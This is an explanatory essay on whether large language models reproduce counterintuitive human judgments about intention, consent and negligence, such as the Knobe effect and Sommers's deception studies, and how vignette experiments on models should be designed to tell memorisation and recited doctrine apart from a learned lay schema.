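# Whether Large Language Models Reproduce Counterintuitive Human Moral and Legal Intuitions, and What It Would Show

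## What is being tested, and why surprising human judgments are used

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and law want to know whether the models also judge intention, fault and consent as ordinary people do. One way to find out is to give a model a short story that human volunteers have already read. In the best-known of these stories, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He replies that he does not care at all about harming the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In a second version, the chairman is just as indifferent, but the programme helps the environment. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally. In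 *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) put the stories to people in a Manhattan park, and 82% called the harm intentional, while 23% called the help intentional.

The chairman's knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories. Philosophers had mostly assumed that whether a foreseen effect is good or bad has no bearing on whether someone brought it about intentionally, so the result surprised them. It is now called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. Twenty years later, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat, and all four models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's. A model could arrive at such an answer in several ways, only some of which involve having learned how people judge.

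### The vignette method

Knobe's study belongs to experimental philosophy, in which philosophers ask people without philosophical training about concepts such as intention or causation, instead of relying only on their own judgment. Experimental jurisprudence does the same for legal concepts such as consent and negligence. Both fields rely on vignettes, short stories in which the experimenter can change one detail. Each reader receives one version at random, and all readers answer the same question. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the changed detail. Readers do not have to explain their answers, which helps because people are often wrong about why they think what they think.

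Almeida and colleagues apply the method to models for much the same reason. A model will readily offer an explanation of its verdict, but it has no special access to the process that produced it, and the safety rules companies build in affect what it says about itself. Comparing its answers across versions of a story avoids the need for self-report. The researchers use words like "intuition" and "judgment" for models while staying neutral on whether models have mental states. If models have none, the words refer to something that plays a similar role in a fundamentally different kind of system.

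Developers build a model in two stages, and either could be the source of a human-like answer. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, which can include legal textbooks, published psychology experiments and ordinary quarrels about who was to blame. The result is a base model. In the second stage, the developers train it further on instructions and on human ratings of its answers, which adds the raters' preferences and the developer's own rules. The result is the fine-tuned model that the public uses. The choice of model can change the result of a test. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, found little sign of the side-effect effect in three base models and a clear effect in their fine-tuned versions.

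### Why an expected answer is weak evidence

Suppose someone asks a model whether a factory owner was negligent in leaving out a cheap guard that would have prevented a likely and serious injury. The model answers yes and cites the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. On this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. The answer is correct and most people would agree with it. It is also close to worthless as evidence of how the model judges, because books on negligence law explain the formula and a model trained on them can repeat it. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, compares two students, one of whom has memorised the answer key to an exam while the other has learned the formulas. Their marks on that exam will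 not tell them apart.

An answer multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by the ratio of the answer's probability under the first to its probability under the second. If a model that recites and a model that judges would each say "negligent" almost every time, this ratio is close to 1 and the answer barely changes the odds.

A counterintuitive finding is a result about ordinary people that theory or legal doctrine did not predict. Such a finding can provide evidence about whether a model is only repeating textbooks. In one experiment that Arbel repeats on models, the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger gave people accident stories and varied both the cost of a precaution and the number of people who usually take it. The readers' verdicts depended mainly on what other people do. Textbooks instead treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as decisive, and say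 that the verdict should depend mainly on weighing costs and risks. A model that only repeated textbooks should therefore give more weight to cost than to custom, so one that does the opposite must have learned to do so from another source.

A model that gives the surprising lay answer might still have learned it from Jaeger's article. Testing surprising judgments helps rule out that a model is repeating doctrine, but not that it has memorized the experiment. It may well make memorization more likely, since surprising results are the ones people cite, teach and argue about online. The chairman story is an extreme case of this. In advance, we can say only that a surprising lay answer looks harder to produce by rote than an expected one.

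### Four explanations of a human-like answer

When a model reproduces the human pattern, there are four possible explanations, and more than one can be true. A model may well have memorized the chairman case and also learned something general about how people attribute intention.

The model may be reciting doctrine, the rules and tests found in cases, statutes, treatises and textbooks. This explains a great deal where doctrine and lay opinion agree, but it explains the chairman case poorly. The closest thing to doctrine there is a philosophical analysis such as Alfred Mele's from 2001, which holds that side effects are never intentional. A model that followed Mele would answer "no" to both versions of the case.

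A model that gives the same judgments as people may be recalling the published study. Knobe's paper gives the full text of the stories along with the percentages, and later papers reprint both. Almeida and colleagues concede that their chairman test is open to this objection. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same worry about famous moral dilemmas. The models discussed them with the learning of a graduate student in moral philosophy, which made it hard to tell whether they had worked out a judgment from the facts or were repeating a well-rehearsed summary. Recall should help a model with a well-known story but not with an unpublished one.

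A model could also pass the test by relying on a surface cue. Knobe's two corporate stories differ only in the words "harm" and "help" and in one conjunction ("but it will also harm", "and it will also help"). In ordinary writing, "harm" often appears near talk of blame and guilt, so a model could answer "intentional" whenever the word appears, without tracking what the chairman knew or wanted.

Some evidence suggests that models take shortcuts of this general sort. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test on 30 moral scenarios for which earlier work had found close agreement between models and people. The agreement held on the original wording. But when the researchers changed a few words in ways that altered the meaning, human ratings moved and the models' ratings hardly did, least of all those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. For example, people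 thought it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, while the models called both unethical. The models could have been reacting to the idea of trapping animals or recalling the original item, and the result does not show which. They were also old or small models even in 2025, and stronger ones may do better. Whichever models are used, studies need to check that a match on familiar wording survives rewording before giving it much weight.

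A similar ambiguity arises inside the network. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" to examine what a component responds to when it makes the model more likely to continue with "justified". It could be moral content, but it could equally be any kind of evaluation, including verdicts on rudeness or imprudence, or just a cue word.

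The remaining explanation is that the model has learned a lay schema, the implicit pattern by which people without legal training judge things like consent, fault or intention. Arbel describes schemas as frameworks that people build up over a lifetime among other people and find as hard to put into words as how to tie a shoelace. They can be complex and even inconsistent, which is partly why theorists fail to predict them. A model with a lay schema would have learned a similar general pattern in training and would apply it to new stories. Its answer should stay the same when rewording leaves the facts unchanged, and should change when a small edit alters the facts that matter to people.

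Arbel expects language models to have schemas because people display theirs whenever they argue in writing about who was careless or who was cheated, and because these models are best at finding patterns in writing. Another argument compares the size of a model with the amount of text it learned from. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 tokens for every parameter. It cannot have stored all that text word for word, so it must have compressed it by generalising.

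The argument is sound, but it does not rule out memorisation. A model that cannot store all of its training text can still store what appears there often, and the chairman story is the kind of text that would. A model that has to generalise also may not generalise about intention the way people do. Arbel grants that what a model learns this way may be superficial, crude or mistaken, and proposes experiments to check.

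### Judging, and predicting what others would judge

Even if a model has a lay schema, its answer could be its default judgment (the one it gives when nobody has asked it to speak for anyone else) or a prediction of what other people would say. These may differ, just as a lawyer's own reading of a contract may differ from the reading she expects from a jury.

The instructions largely determine whether an experiment measures a model's default judgments or its ability to predict lay opinion. Almeida and colleagues told each model that it was an artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes on psychological scales, so a human-like answer in their study is evidence about the default. Arbel gave models a persona, a description of an invented person, and told them to answer from that person's perspective and not their own. One persona was Mary Alvarez, a married 61-year-old homeowner with a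 high-school education. A human-like answer under these instructions shows that the model can predict lay opinion, but the model could still answer like a law professor by default. Arbel also ran the experiments without personas for comparison.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares a model's answers to three questions about the same situation: whether it would be right to report someone, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would.

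Fine-tuning teaches a model to be an agreeable assistant, and it is hard to separate that manner from moral judgment even in the model's default answers. The eight models in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* kept adding that reasonable people disagree and that they had no personal preferences.

Accurately predicting a group's moral opinions is useful, but it does not show that the group is right. Delphi is an example of blurring this distinction. Researchers trained the model on 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected to the narrowness of that group, especially because Delphi's developers presented it as a future source of moral judgment and not simply as a representation of what those workers had said.

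### Who wants to know

Arbel offers simulated laypeople to courts and regulators as a cheap check on what a "reasonable person" would think. Courts and regulators need good predictions of lay opinion, and the model's default judgment matters little to them as long as those predictions are accurate.

Psychologists who hope to use models as simulated participants also want predictions, but they need more than matching verdicts because they usually study what leads people to a verdict. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the physician's moral character across the different versions as people did. But they judged the whistleblower to be more helpful, less self-interested and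 less hostile than people did, which a psychologist who collected only the character ratings would have missed.

For researchers who study the character of models, a model's default answers matter most, since they are closer to what it will act on when no one has told it whom to imitate. Resembling people in these answers is not necessarily good. Raimondi and colleagues treat the side-effect effect as a bias and look for a way to remove it from the network. Almeida and colleagues leave open whether the effect is a bias, but they warn that a very capable model in perfect agreement with mistaken human intuitions could be as dangerous as one that disagrees with people.

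## Choosing human findings that separate the rival explanations

A human finding can help test whether a model has learned a lay schema only if the rival explanations predict different answers from the model. Many findings don't meet this condition.

### How much a match can show

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure how diagnostic a finding is. Let S be the hypothesis that the model has a lay schema, D the hypothesis that it recites doctrine, and E the observation that its answers show the human pattern. Then

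P(S | E) / P(D | E) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | D)].

The left side is the odds of S over D after the test, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is all the test contributes.

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose that a model with a lay schema would reproduce a certain pattern with probability 0.8, rather than 1, because the schema may be crude or the wording of the prompt may interfere. If doctrine points the other way, a model reciting doctrine would show the pattern only by accident, say with probability 0.1. A match then favours the schema by 0.8 / 0.1, or 8 to 1, and someone who started with even odds should become about 89% confident in the schema. If doctrine would itself produce the pattern with probability 0.6, the ratio drops to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33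 to 1, and the same person should be only about 57% confident.

A model's failure to show the human pattern is also more informative when doctrine disagrees with people. With the same numbers, a failure favours the doctrine explanation by 4.5 to 1 (0.9 / 0.2) if doctrine disagrees with people, but only by 2 to 1 (0.4 / 0.2) if it mostly agrees with them.

A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations. A model that has memorised the published experiment might reproduce its result with probability 0.9. The same match that favours the schema over doctrine by 8 to 1 would then slightly favour memorisation over the schema, by about 1.1 to 1 (0.9 / 0.8).

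Courts, treatises and professors disagree about what the doctrine is, and we do not know in advance which of them a model reciting doctrine would follow. If it were equally likely to follow a rule that gives the human pattern with probability 0.1 and one that gives it with probability 0.6, the average probability would be 0.35 and the ratio about 2.3 to 1. Much of a test's strength therefore depends on whether doctrine disagrees with people, which anyone can check against the legal texts.

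The human finding also has to be reliable. If people do not consistently show a pattern, a model that shows it has only matched a chance result.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

Knobe's chairman experiment had only 78 participants. He gave each of them one of the two stories at random, and asked whether the chairman had acted intentionally and how much blame or praise he deserved on a scale from 0 to 6. The gap between the two groups' answers about intention was still much too large to put down to chance. The result might have depended on some peculiarity in how people think about companies and pollution, so Knobe gave another pair of stories to 42 more people. In these, a lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, knowing the order will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire or, in the help version, out of it. In both versions, he only wants the hill and does not care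 what happens to the soldiers. In the harm group, 77% said he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire, while 70% of the help group said he did not intentionally take them out of it.

The two lieutenant stories are harder to tell apart by a single word than the two chairman stories. Both lieutenant stories contain the word "killed", because the soldiers in the help version narrowly escape death, so a crude association between violent words and blame would not be enough to produce the human pattern. But the two versions differ in several details, so a model could still be using some other cue.

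Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 points of blame for the bad effect and 1.4 points of praise for the good one. Those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional (a correlation of .53). Knobe suggested that people's greater readiness to blame than to praise might explain why they call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones.

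Later studies with far more participants have mostly confirmed the effect. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, found a difference between the two groups of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's original study. Another project that year, on the reproducibility of experimental philosophy, also replicated the effect.

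*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) gives the best estimate for a whole population, based on a survey of a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of those surveyed, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. This gap of 83 percentage points is much wider than Knobe's 59. The gap was about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points wider among managers than among other people. The paper presents these group differences as hypotheses for later work, because it compared many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons. Answers depended almost entirely on which story a person had read, and age, education and personality explained little.

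At least one study clearly failed to find the Knobe effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh gave 416 Iranian university students one of 16 scenarios each, half of them harmful and half helpful. Only 26 students read each scenario, but groups of that size should easily reveal a gap as wide as Knobe's, so sample size alone is a poor explanation. The cause could be the population, the language or the new scenarios. Until someone finds out which, researchers should not assume that every new pair of harm and help stories will produce the effect in people. If they write new stories for a model, they should also test them on human readers.

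#### What doctrine predicts about intention

Accounts of intentional action differ on whether side effects can be intentional. Mele's analysis gives "no" for both chairman stories, but according to Knobe, Mele abandoned that analysis in response to an early version of the experiment. Michael Bratman's analysis allows that some side effects are intentional. American tort law has its own definition of intent in section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law published by the American Law Institute. It says that people intend the consequences they want and those they believe are substantially certain to follow. The chairman has heard that the programme will affect the environment, so a model that applied this definition consistently would answer "yes" to both stories.

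People answer "yes" when the chairman's side effect is harmful and "no" when it is helpful, whereas reciting a single definition would give the same answer to both. Reproducing the human pattern would therefore be strong evidence against plain recitation. However, because tort law is about harm, a model might recall the tort definition only when it reads about harm. It would then give the human answers by reciting law in one story and relying on something else in the other. This explanation seems roundabout but possible. The fame of the case remains a more serious weakness.

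#### Mistake or correct use of the word

Philosophers disagree about what the human result means. Knobe takes it to show that moral considerations play an important role in how people use the word "intentionally". Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman accept that people talk this way, but doubt that it reveals what people mean by the concept. A reader may say "intentionally" to blame the chairman, feeling that "not intentionally" would let him off. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Mark Alicke think readers are making some kind of mistake, but Hugh McCann disagrees. A review of the debate, *The Knobe Effect*, divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not.

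Another account, from Frank Hindriks, keeps the traditional idea that judgments of intention are about the agent's frame of mind, not how good or bad the outcome is. On his view, roughly, a side effect is intentional if the agent believed it gave him a reason not to act and acted anyway. The chairman knows that harm to the environment counts against his programme, whereas a benefit does not. If Hindriks is right, people who give the usual answers are using the concept correctly. The philosopher Florian Cova has challenged this account with new experiments. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that any one explanation fits everybody, since some people do not show the effect and its strength varies between groups.

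This dispute affects which stories are worth giving to a model. Changing what the chairman believes about the harm, while keeping the harm the same, should change people's answers if the effect comes from his frame of mind, but should matter less if it comes from the badness of the outcome. The two original stories cannot separate these possibilities, because the outcome and the chairman's view of it change together. A model that matches people's answers to both stories might have learned how people think about intention, or only when they call an act intentional in order to blame someone.

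### Consent after a lie

Legal and philosophical writing on consent usually starts from the rule that people must give consent knowingly, competently and freely. Under this rule, fraud defeats consent just as threats and incapacity do. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), calls this the canonical view and reports that most Americans she surveyed did not share it. In more than two dozen stories about subjects such as surgery, police searches, contracts and sex, they thought that people who had agreed because of a lie had still consented.

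Some lies, however, seemed to defeat consent. Sommers gave each of 152 people one of three stories about a woman who agrees to sex after a deception, and asked them to rate her consent from 0 to 100. The average rating was 79 when the man had lied about being married, 46 when he had lied about having HIV, and 26 when he was pretending to be his twin brother, who was the woman's boyfriend.

Two theories could explain why impersonation is different. According to the materiality theory, what matters is how important the fact was to the deceived person, and people care more about whom they sleep with than about whether that person is married. According to the essentiality theory, the partner's identity is part of the act itself, so the deceived person never agreed to the act that took place. Impersonation cases cannot decide between the theories, because identity is both very important to people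 and part of the act.

Sommers therefore wrote three new pairs of stories in which the lie about the more essential feature mattered less to the person deceived. In one pair, Steve buys a $50 toy to give to charity, but he does so to earn reward points for a trip to Europe and does not much care what the toy is. The salesperson tells him either that the toy is a bicycle when it is a camera, or that the purchase earns points when it does not. In another pair, Brett volunteers as a practice patient for medical students because he wants to be useful. The professor either examines his ears after promising to examine his abdomen, or falsely promises that the students will learn something new. The third pair is about a customer in a tattoo parlour.

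The study had 604 participants, each of whom read one version of one story. They saw less consent after the essential lie than after the material lie (p < .001), and the difference did not vary reliably in size between the three subjects. Arbel reports average consent ratings of 3.68 after the essential lie and 4.72 after the material lie, on a scale from 1 to 7. The midpoint is 4, so on average people leaned towards "no consent" after the essential lie and "consent" after the material lie. Participants also guessed how much the fact had mattered to the deceived person, with averages of 5.46 for the essential lie and 6.31 for the material lie.

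Arbel calls it a paradox that the lie which matters more does less damage to consent, and he tests whether models reproduce both the importance ratings and the consent ratings. Only the consent ratings can distinguish a model that has a lay schema from one that recites doctrine. Either model should get the importance ratings right if it understands the story, because Sommers wrote the stories so that the material lie would matter more to the victim, and asked about importance to check that readers had noticed.

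#### Whether the law really predicts the reverse

According to Arbel, legal doctrine would predict the opposite of the lay pattern, because lies that matter more to victims should destroy consent more completely. He cites Sommers's statement that material deception defeats consent under the canonical view, but this statement does not rank lies by importance. People thought that even the essential lies mattered a good deal, so on the canonical view both kinds of lie should defeat consent. Predicting the opposite pattern requires the further assumption that consent shrinks as the importance of the lie grows. That assumption is close to the materiality theory, which some philosophers defend, but it does not follow from the canonical rule.

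The common law has long drawn a distinction that ranks the cases in the same order as laypeople do. Fraud in the factum is a lie about the act or the document itself, and fraud in the inducement is a lie about some other matter that leads a person to agree. Perkins and Boyce explain in their treatise on criminal law that the law recognises no consent after fraud in the factum, because what happened is not what the person agreed to. Consent after fraud in the inducement is as effective as any other. Sommers writes that lay judgments roughly follow this distinction and calls the parallel remarkable.

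Section 892B(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts supports the same conclusion. It makes consent ineffective if the person was substantially mistaken about the nature of the invasion or how much harm to expect, and the other party knew of the mistake or caused it by a misrepresentation. Sommers cites the section for the rule that a fake doctor who touches someone for a "medical exam" commits battery. The section would seem to make Brett's consent to the ear examination ineffective, since he agreed to have a different part of his body examined. The lie about whether the students would learn anything does not concern the touching or any harm from it.

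The Restatement (Second) of Contracts treats lies about the essence of a deal as more damaging to agreement than lies about its attractions. Under section 163, a lie about a contract's character or essential terms can mean that the victim never agreed, so no contract exists. Under section 164, other fraudulent or material lies leave a contract in place, but the victim may cancel it.

Section 163 may not apply to Steve's purchase, because it protects only people who did not know the essential terms and had no reasonable opportunity to learn them. Steve had signed a contract, and he discovered the lie when he looked at it again, so a court might say that he could have read it in the shop. He could then cancel the contract after either lie, so the law would still not treat the lie about the points as more serious than the lie about the toy.

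Court decisions are less orderly than the Restatements, but some of them fit the lay pattern too. In 1888 a New York court treated John De Leon as a kidnapper for luring a young woman onto a ship to Panama with the promise of a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. Two years later, another New York court dealt with a man who had boarded a ship to Mexico for a railway job that was supposed to pay 35 American dollars a month but really paid one Mexican dollar. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime". The two decisions, which Sommers presents as an example of inconsistency, look more consistent if we notice that De Leon lied about what the work was and the railway recruiter lied about the pay.

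A model that recited the law could easily give the lay answer in this experiment. The illustrative figure of 0.6 is therefore more accurate here than 0.1, and a match should be only weak evidence against recitation. It would be stronger evidence against the possibility that the model has absorbed the views of legal scholars, many of whom call the old distinction arbitrary and want to abolish it.

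#### A better test in the same article

Another of Sommers's experiments shows a clearer disagreement between people and doctrine. Each of 151 participants read one of three stories in which Ann agrees to sleep with Kevin. In one he has lied about being married, in another he has threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret, and in the third he has bought her drinks until she can hardly stand. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated her consent at 5.46 after the lie, 3.15 after the threat and 3.92 after the drinks.

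On the canonical view, Ann does not consent in any of these cases. Someone who thinks a bare "yes" is enough would say that she consents in all of them. The criminal law differs from both views. In most American states, obtaining sex by a lie or a nonphysical threat is not rape, so the law is more tolerant of Kevin's threat than laypeople are. A model that matched people on all three stories could not have done so by applying any one of these rules.

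How badly Kevin behaves does not fully explain the pattern. In a pilot test, 100 people rated the wrongness, from 0 to 100, of several ways of getting someone to agree to sex. Lying about being married scored 92 and threatening to reveal the secret scored 91. A model's answers might still depend on the mention of a threat or drunkenness, since people often write about both when they discuss rape. Stories about surgery or contracts would help rule this out, provided researchers first collect human answers to them.

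#### What counts as the essence of an act

Sommers considers other explanations of why people think deception leaves consent intact. One is that they blame the victim for being naive, as many participants did, saying, for instance, that Ann could have asked around about Kevin. But it would be just as easy to blame her for drinking too much, and participants did not think this made her consent more real. Another is that people perhaps think of consent as wanting something wholeheartedly at the time, which would explain why threats defeat it and lies do not. The twin brother case is a counterexample, because the woman wants to sleep with the man she sees, and participants still thought she did not consent.

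That leaves the idea of essence. Critics of the legal distinction complain that there is no principled way to decide which facts belong to the act and which are collateral. If the only sign that a lie is essential is that people think it defeats consent, the explanation is circular. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looks for an independent sign in how people describe actions. The "by" test, which relies on how we say that someone did one thing *by* doing another, predicted people's judgments of consent. A second test, which relies on what people say someone is "basically doing", did not.

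Researchers who test models need new stories, because a model may have memorized the old ones. Without an independent test of essence, they cannot know in advance which lies in a new story people will treat as essential. The "by" test offers a way to predict this before asking people or models about consent.

It is also unclear whether laypeople are making a mistake. Sommers points out that consent is usually thought to exist so that people can decide for themselves which activities are worth doing. Laypeople apply a fixed standard of which facts count, whatever the deceived person cares about. Brett cares much more about being useful than about which part of his body the professor examines, but people give more weight to the part of the body. On the usual view of consent, this is an error. Sommers does not conclude that the law should follow lay opinion. She values the findings mainly because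 jurors have to decide questions of consent, often with little guidance.

### Common practice and cost in negligence

Jaeger's experiment on accidents and precautions, published in 2021, had 99 participants, according to Arbel. Each participant read four stories, which covered every combination of how many people took the precaution (10% or 90%) and whether it was worth its cost. Jaeger combined each verdict and the participant's confidence in it into a 21-point score, on which a higher number means more negligent.

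The average score was 15.25 when 90% of people took the precaution and 10.27 when only 10% did, a difference of 4.98 points. Cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .134). This does not show that people ignore cost. Arbel's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is −0.35 to 2.56 points for cost, so people may well care a little about it. The interval for common practice is 3.39 to 6.58 points. Because the two intervals do not overlap, common practice clearly had more influence than cost in these stories.

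This partly agrees with the law, which treats common practice as evidence of reasonable care. Oliver Wendell Holmes said so for the Supreme Court in 1903, and Learned Hand took the same position in 1932. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "strictly it is never its measure". A model that recited these cases would also call a person more negligent for leaving out a precaution that nearly everyone takes. An effect of common practice alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has a lay schema.

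The rival explanations differ mainly on the effect of cost. Under the Hand formula, changing a precaution from worthwhile to wasteful should reverse the verdict, so the ratings of a model that applied the formula strictly would move a long way along the 21-point scale. Laypeople's ratings hardly moved. This weak effect of cost is the most useful part of the finding for telling the explanations apart, but it is also the least certain, because it rests on 99 people. Arbel suggests repeating the human study with a larger sample, which would show whether the true effect is close to zero or merely small.

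The two effects are also hard to compare because a change from 10% to 90% covers most of the possible range, while the experimenter chooses how much the cost changes. A larger difference in cost, or a clearer statement of the risk, might have moved people more. The finding supports the claim that common practice outweighed cost in Jaeger's stories, but not the broader claim that people always care more about common practice. Researchers should give a model the same stories with the same numbers before comparing its ordering with people's.

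Whether Jaeger's participants misunderstood negligence depends on what "reasonable person" means. Some scholars treat the reasonable person as an ideal, which would mean the participants gave too much weight to what other people do. Others think the standard describes how people actually behave. Kevin Tobia, whom Arbel cites, argues that reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive. If he is right, participants who relied on common practice were using a legitimate part of the concept, though they may have given it too much weight.

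### Hidden fees

Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers studied fine print in a 2020 article. In the story that Arbel uses, a salesperson and a flyer promise a consumer that there is no fee. The consumer later finds a $2.99 charge for every payment processed, which the contract's fine print allows. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Laypeople rated enforcement highest, followed by consent and then fairness.

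Furth-Matzkin and Sommers call laypeople "contract formalists" because laypeople think a signed contract binds the consumer even when it contradicts what the seller promised. The law generally protects deceived consumers more than laypeople expect. Fraud can make a contract voidable, and Furth-Matzkin and Sommers cite action by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to support their view that the fee is fraudulent. Arbel is less sure and notes that some courts may not regard the practice as deceptive.

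The researchers also gave the same story to people with legal training, which allows a direct check on whether lawyers disagree with laypeople. Arbel describes this group inconsistently, in one place as coming from Harvard and Yale law schools and in another as 92 clerks in California courts. The legally trained group put the three ratings in the same order as laypeople did, but laypeople saw more consent and expected more enforcement. The two groups' ratings of fairness did not differ significantly.

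The order of the ratings is therefore almost useless for deciding whether a model answers like a layperson, because lawyers' ratings fall in the same order, as would those of anyone who has picked up the common complaint that courts enforce unfair fine print. The story also has only one version, so a model has no shift between conditions to reproduce. To separate lay from legal answers, a researcher would have to compare how high the ratings are, which makes sense only if a 4 from a model means about the same as a 4 from a person. That is a more demanding test than checking whether a model's answers move in the right direction.

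### The findings compared

The table shows how well each finding distinguishes a model that applies a lay schema from one that recites doctrine. The ratings don't account for the chance that a model has memorized the published study. That chance is highest for the chairman stories.

| Finding | Lay pattern | Doctrinal prediction | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (Knobe) | Most people call the harm intentional and the help unintentional | Mele's 2001 analysis gives "no" to both; the tort definition of intent gives "yes" to both | High |
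| Essential and material lies (Sommers) | Less consent after the essential lie, although it matters less to the victim | Usually the same order (fraud in the factum, Restatement sections); the canonical view treats both lies alike | Low for consent; almost none for importance |
| Lie, threat and drunkenness (Sommers) | Consent after the lie, much less after the threat or the drinks | The canonical view finds no consent in any case; most state rape laws tolerate both the lie and the threat | Fairly high, if stories on other subjects give the same result |
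| Common practice and cost (Jaeger) | Common practice matters much more than cost | Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but cost should matter more | Moderate for the ordering; low for the effect of common practice alone |
| Hidden fees (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers) | Enforcement highest, then consent, then fairness | Legally trained people give the same order with lower ratings for enforcement and consent | Very low for the order; higher for the size of the ratings |

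## Running the experiment on a language model

Researchers can repeat the experiment behind a human finding with a language model in place of the participants. Arbel (2025) calls this a silicon randomised controlled trial in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, an earlier version of the article on the generative reasonable person. Each session with the model stands in for one participant, and the researcher compares sessions given different versions of a story. The procedure is cheap and quick, but every step involves a choice that can change the result.

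The two main studies made different choices at almost every step.

| Step | Almeida and colleagues | Arbel |
|---|---|---|
| Role given to the model | An artificial intelligence that reacts to vignettes | An invented person, with a second run in the model's default voice |
| Number of answers | About 100 per model and study, 200 for consent | 99 invented people for negligence and 202 for consent, each played by every model |
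| Memory within a session | Earlier questions and answers kept where the human study asked them in sequence, then wiped | A new session with no memory of any other |
| Form of the answer | Numbers only | Free text later turned into scores (hidden fees), or a fixed format that a program can read (negligence) |
| Temperature | Between 0.85 and 1.2, chosen by trial | 1 in the earlier version |

No story went through both protocols, so where the two studies' results differ, the cause could be the stories, the models or the procedure.

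### Writing and assigning the conditions

The model should read the same words as the human participants did, because any change in wording could itself explain a difference between the model and people. The original wording can be hard to recover because authors often scatter it across a methods section, figures and appendices. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that turns a published study into a program. One command shows the participant information, another asks a question, and ordinary code handles the rest, including assigning conditions. The software also flags details that are missing, unclear or contradictory. When 12 social scientists each used it to rebuild a study they already knew, they had to review 98 flagged issues in total, about eight per study.

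The next step is to assign the conditions at random. Sessions without personas all use the same model, so they have no differences in age, mood or politics to balance, but random assignment still helps if, for example, the company updates the model halfway through the run. It matters much more with personas, because a group with a larger share of elderly or conservative characters might answer differently for that reason alone. In the consent experiment, Arbel randomly assigned each of the 202 personas either the essential lie or the material lie, and kept that assignment for all eight models.

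### A fresh session for each answer

Researchers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send it text and receive a reply. The model receives only the text in the current request and retains nothing from earlier ones. Some chat products now keep memories between conversations, but Arbel did not use that feature.

Suppose a model reads a story in which 90% of people take a precaution, and in a separate session reads the same story with the figure changed to 10%. Neither session has any record of the other, so the model cannot adjust one answer to fit the other. If both stories appeared in the same conversation, the model could infer from the changed number that the researcher expected a different answer, or it could keep its answers the same to appear consistent.

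A model's answers can depend heavily on whether it sees one version of a story or both in the same session, as an experiment on hindsight shows. Kneer and Skoczeń wrote stories in which someone takes a risk that turns out either badly or harmlessly. People who read the bad ending judge the person more harshly, although the risk was the same. When the same people read both endings, the difference mostly shrinks. Almeida and colleagues ran both designs on four models. With one ending per session, GPT-4's answers differed strongly between endings on all six questions. With both endings in one session, its answers about probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly. It put the objective probability of harm at 50% for both endings in all 99 valid runs.

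The other models did not all react the same way. For Claude 2.1, showing both endings together reduced the effect on negligence from 5.77 to 1.73 standard deviations but raised the effect on blame from 4.47 to 6.37. For Llama 2 Chat, the effects grew on every question but one. The two designs also differed in that the one-ending version had the models estimate the risk before learning what happened. Even so, the comparison gives a good reason not to mix conditions within a session, since nobody could have predicted which way each model's answers would move.

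Fresh sessions do not erase anything the model learned in training, including any published account of the experiment. They also cannot stop a single vignette from hinting at the expected answer. A story about a careless homeowner does not normally mention that 90% of the neighbours took the precaution, so a model may infer that the figure is supposed to matter, even without seeing the 10% version. A shift between conditions could therefore come from a guess about the experimenter's purpose instead of a view about negligence. Arbel presents the method as a control for both memorisation and the tendency to give researchers what they seem to want, but later concedes that it cannot completely rule out such effects. The same weakness affects experiments on human participants, who can also take the hint.

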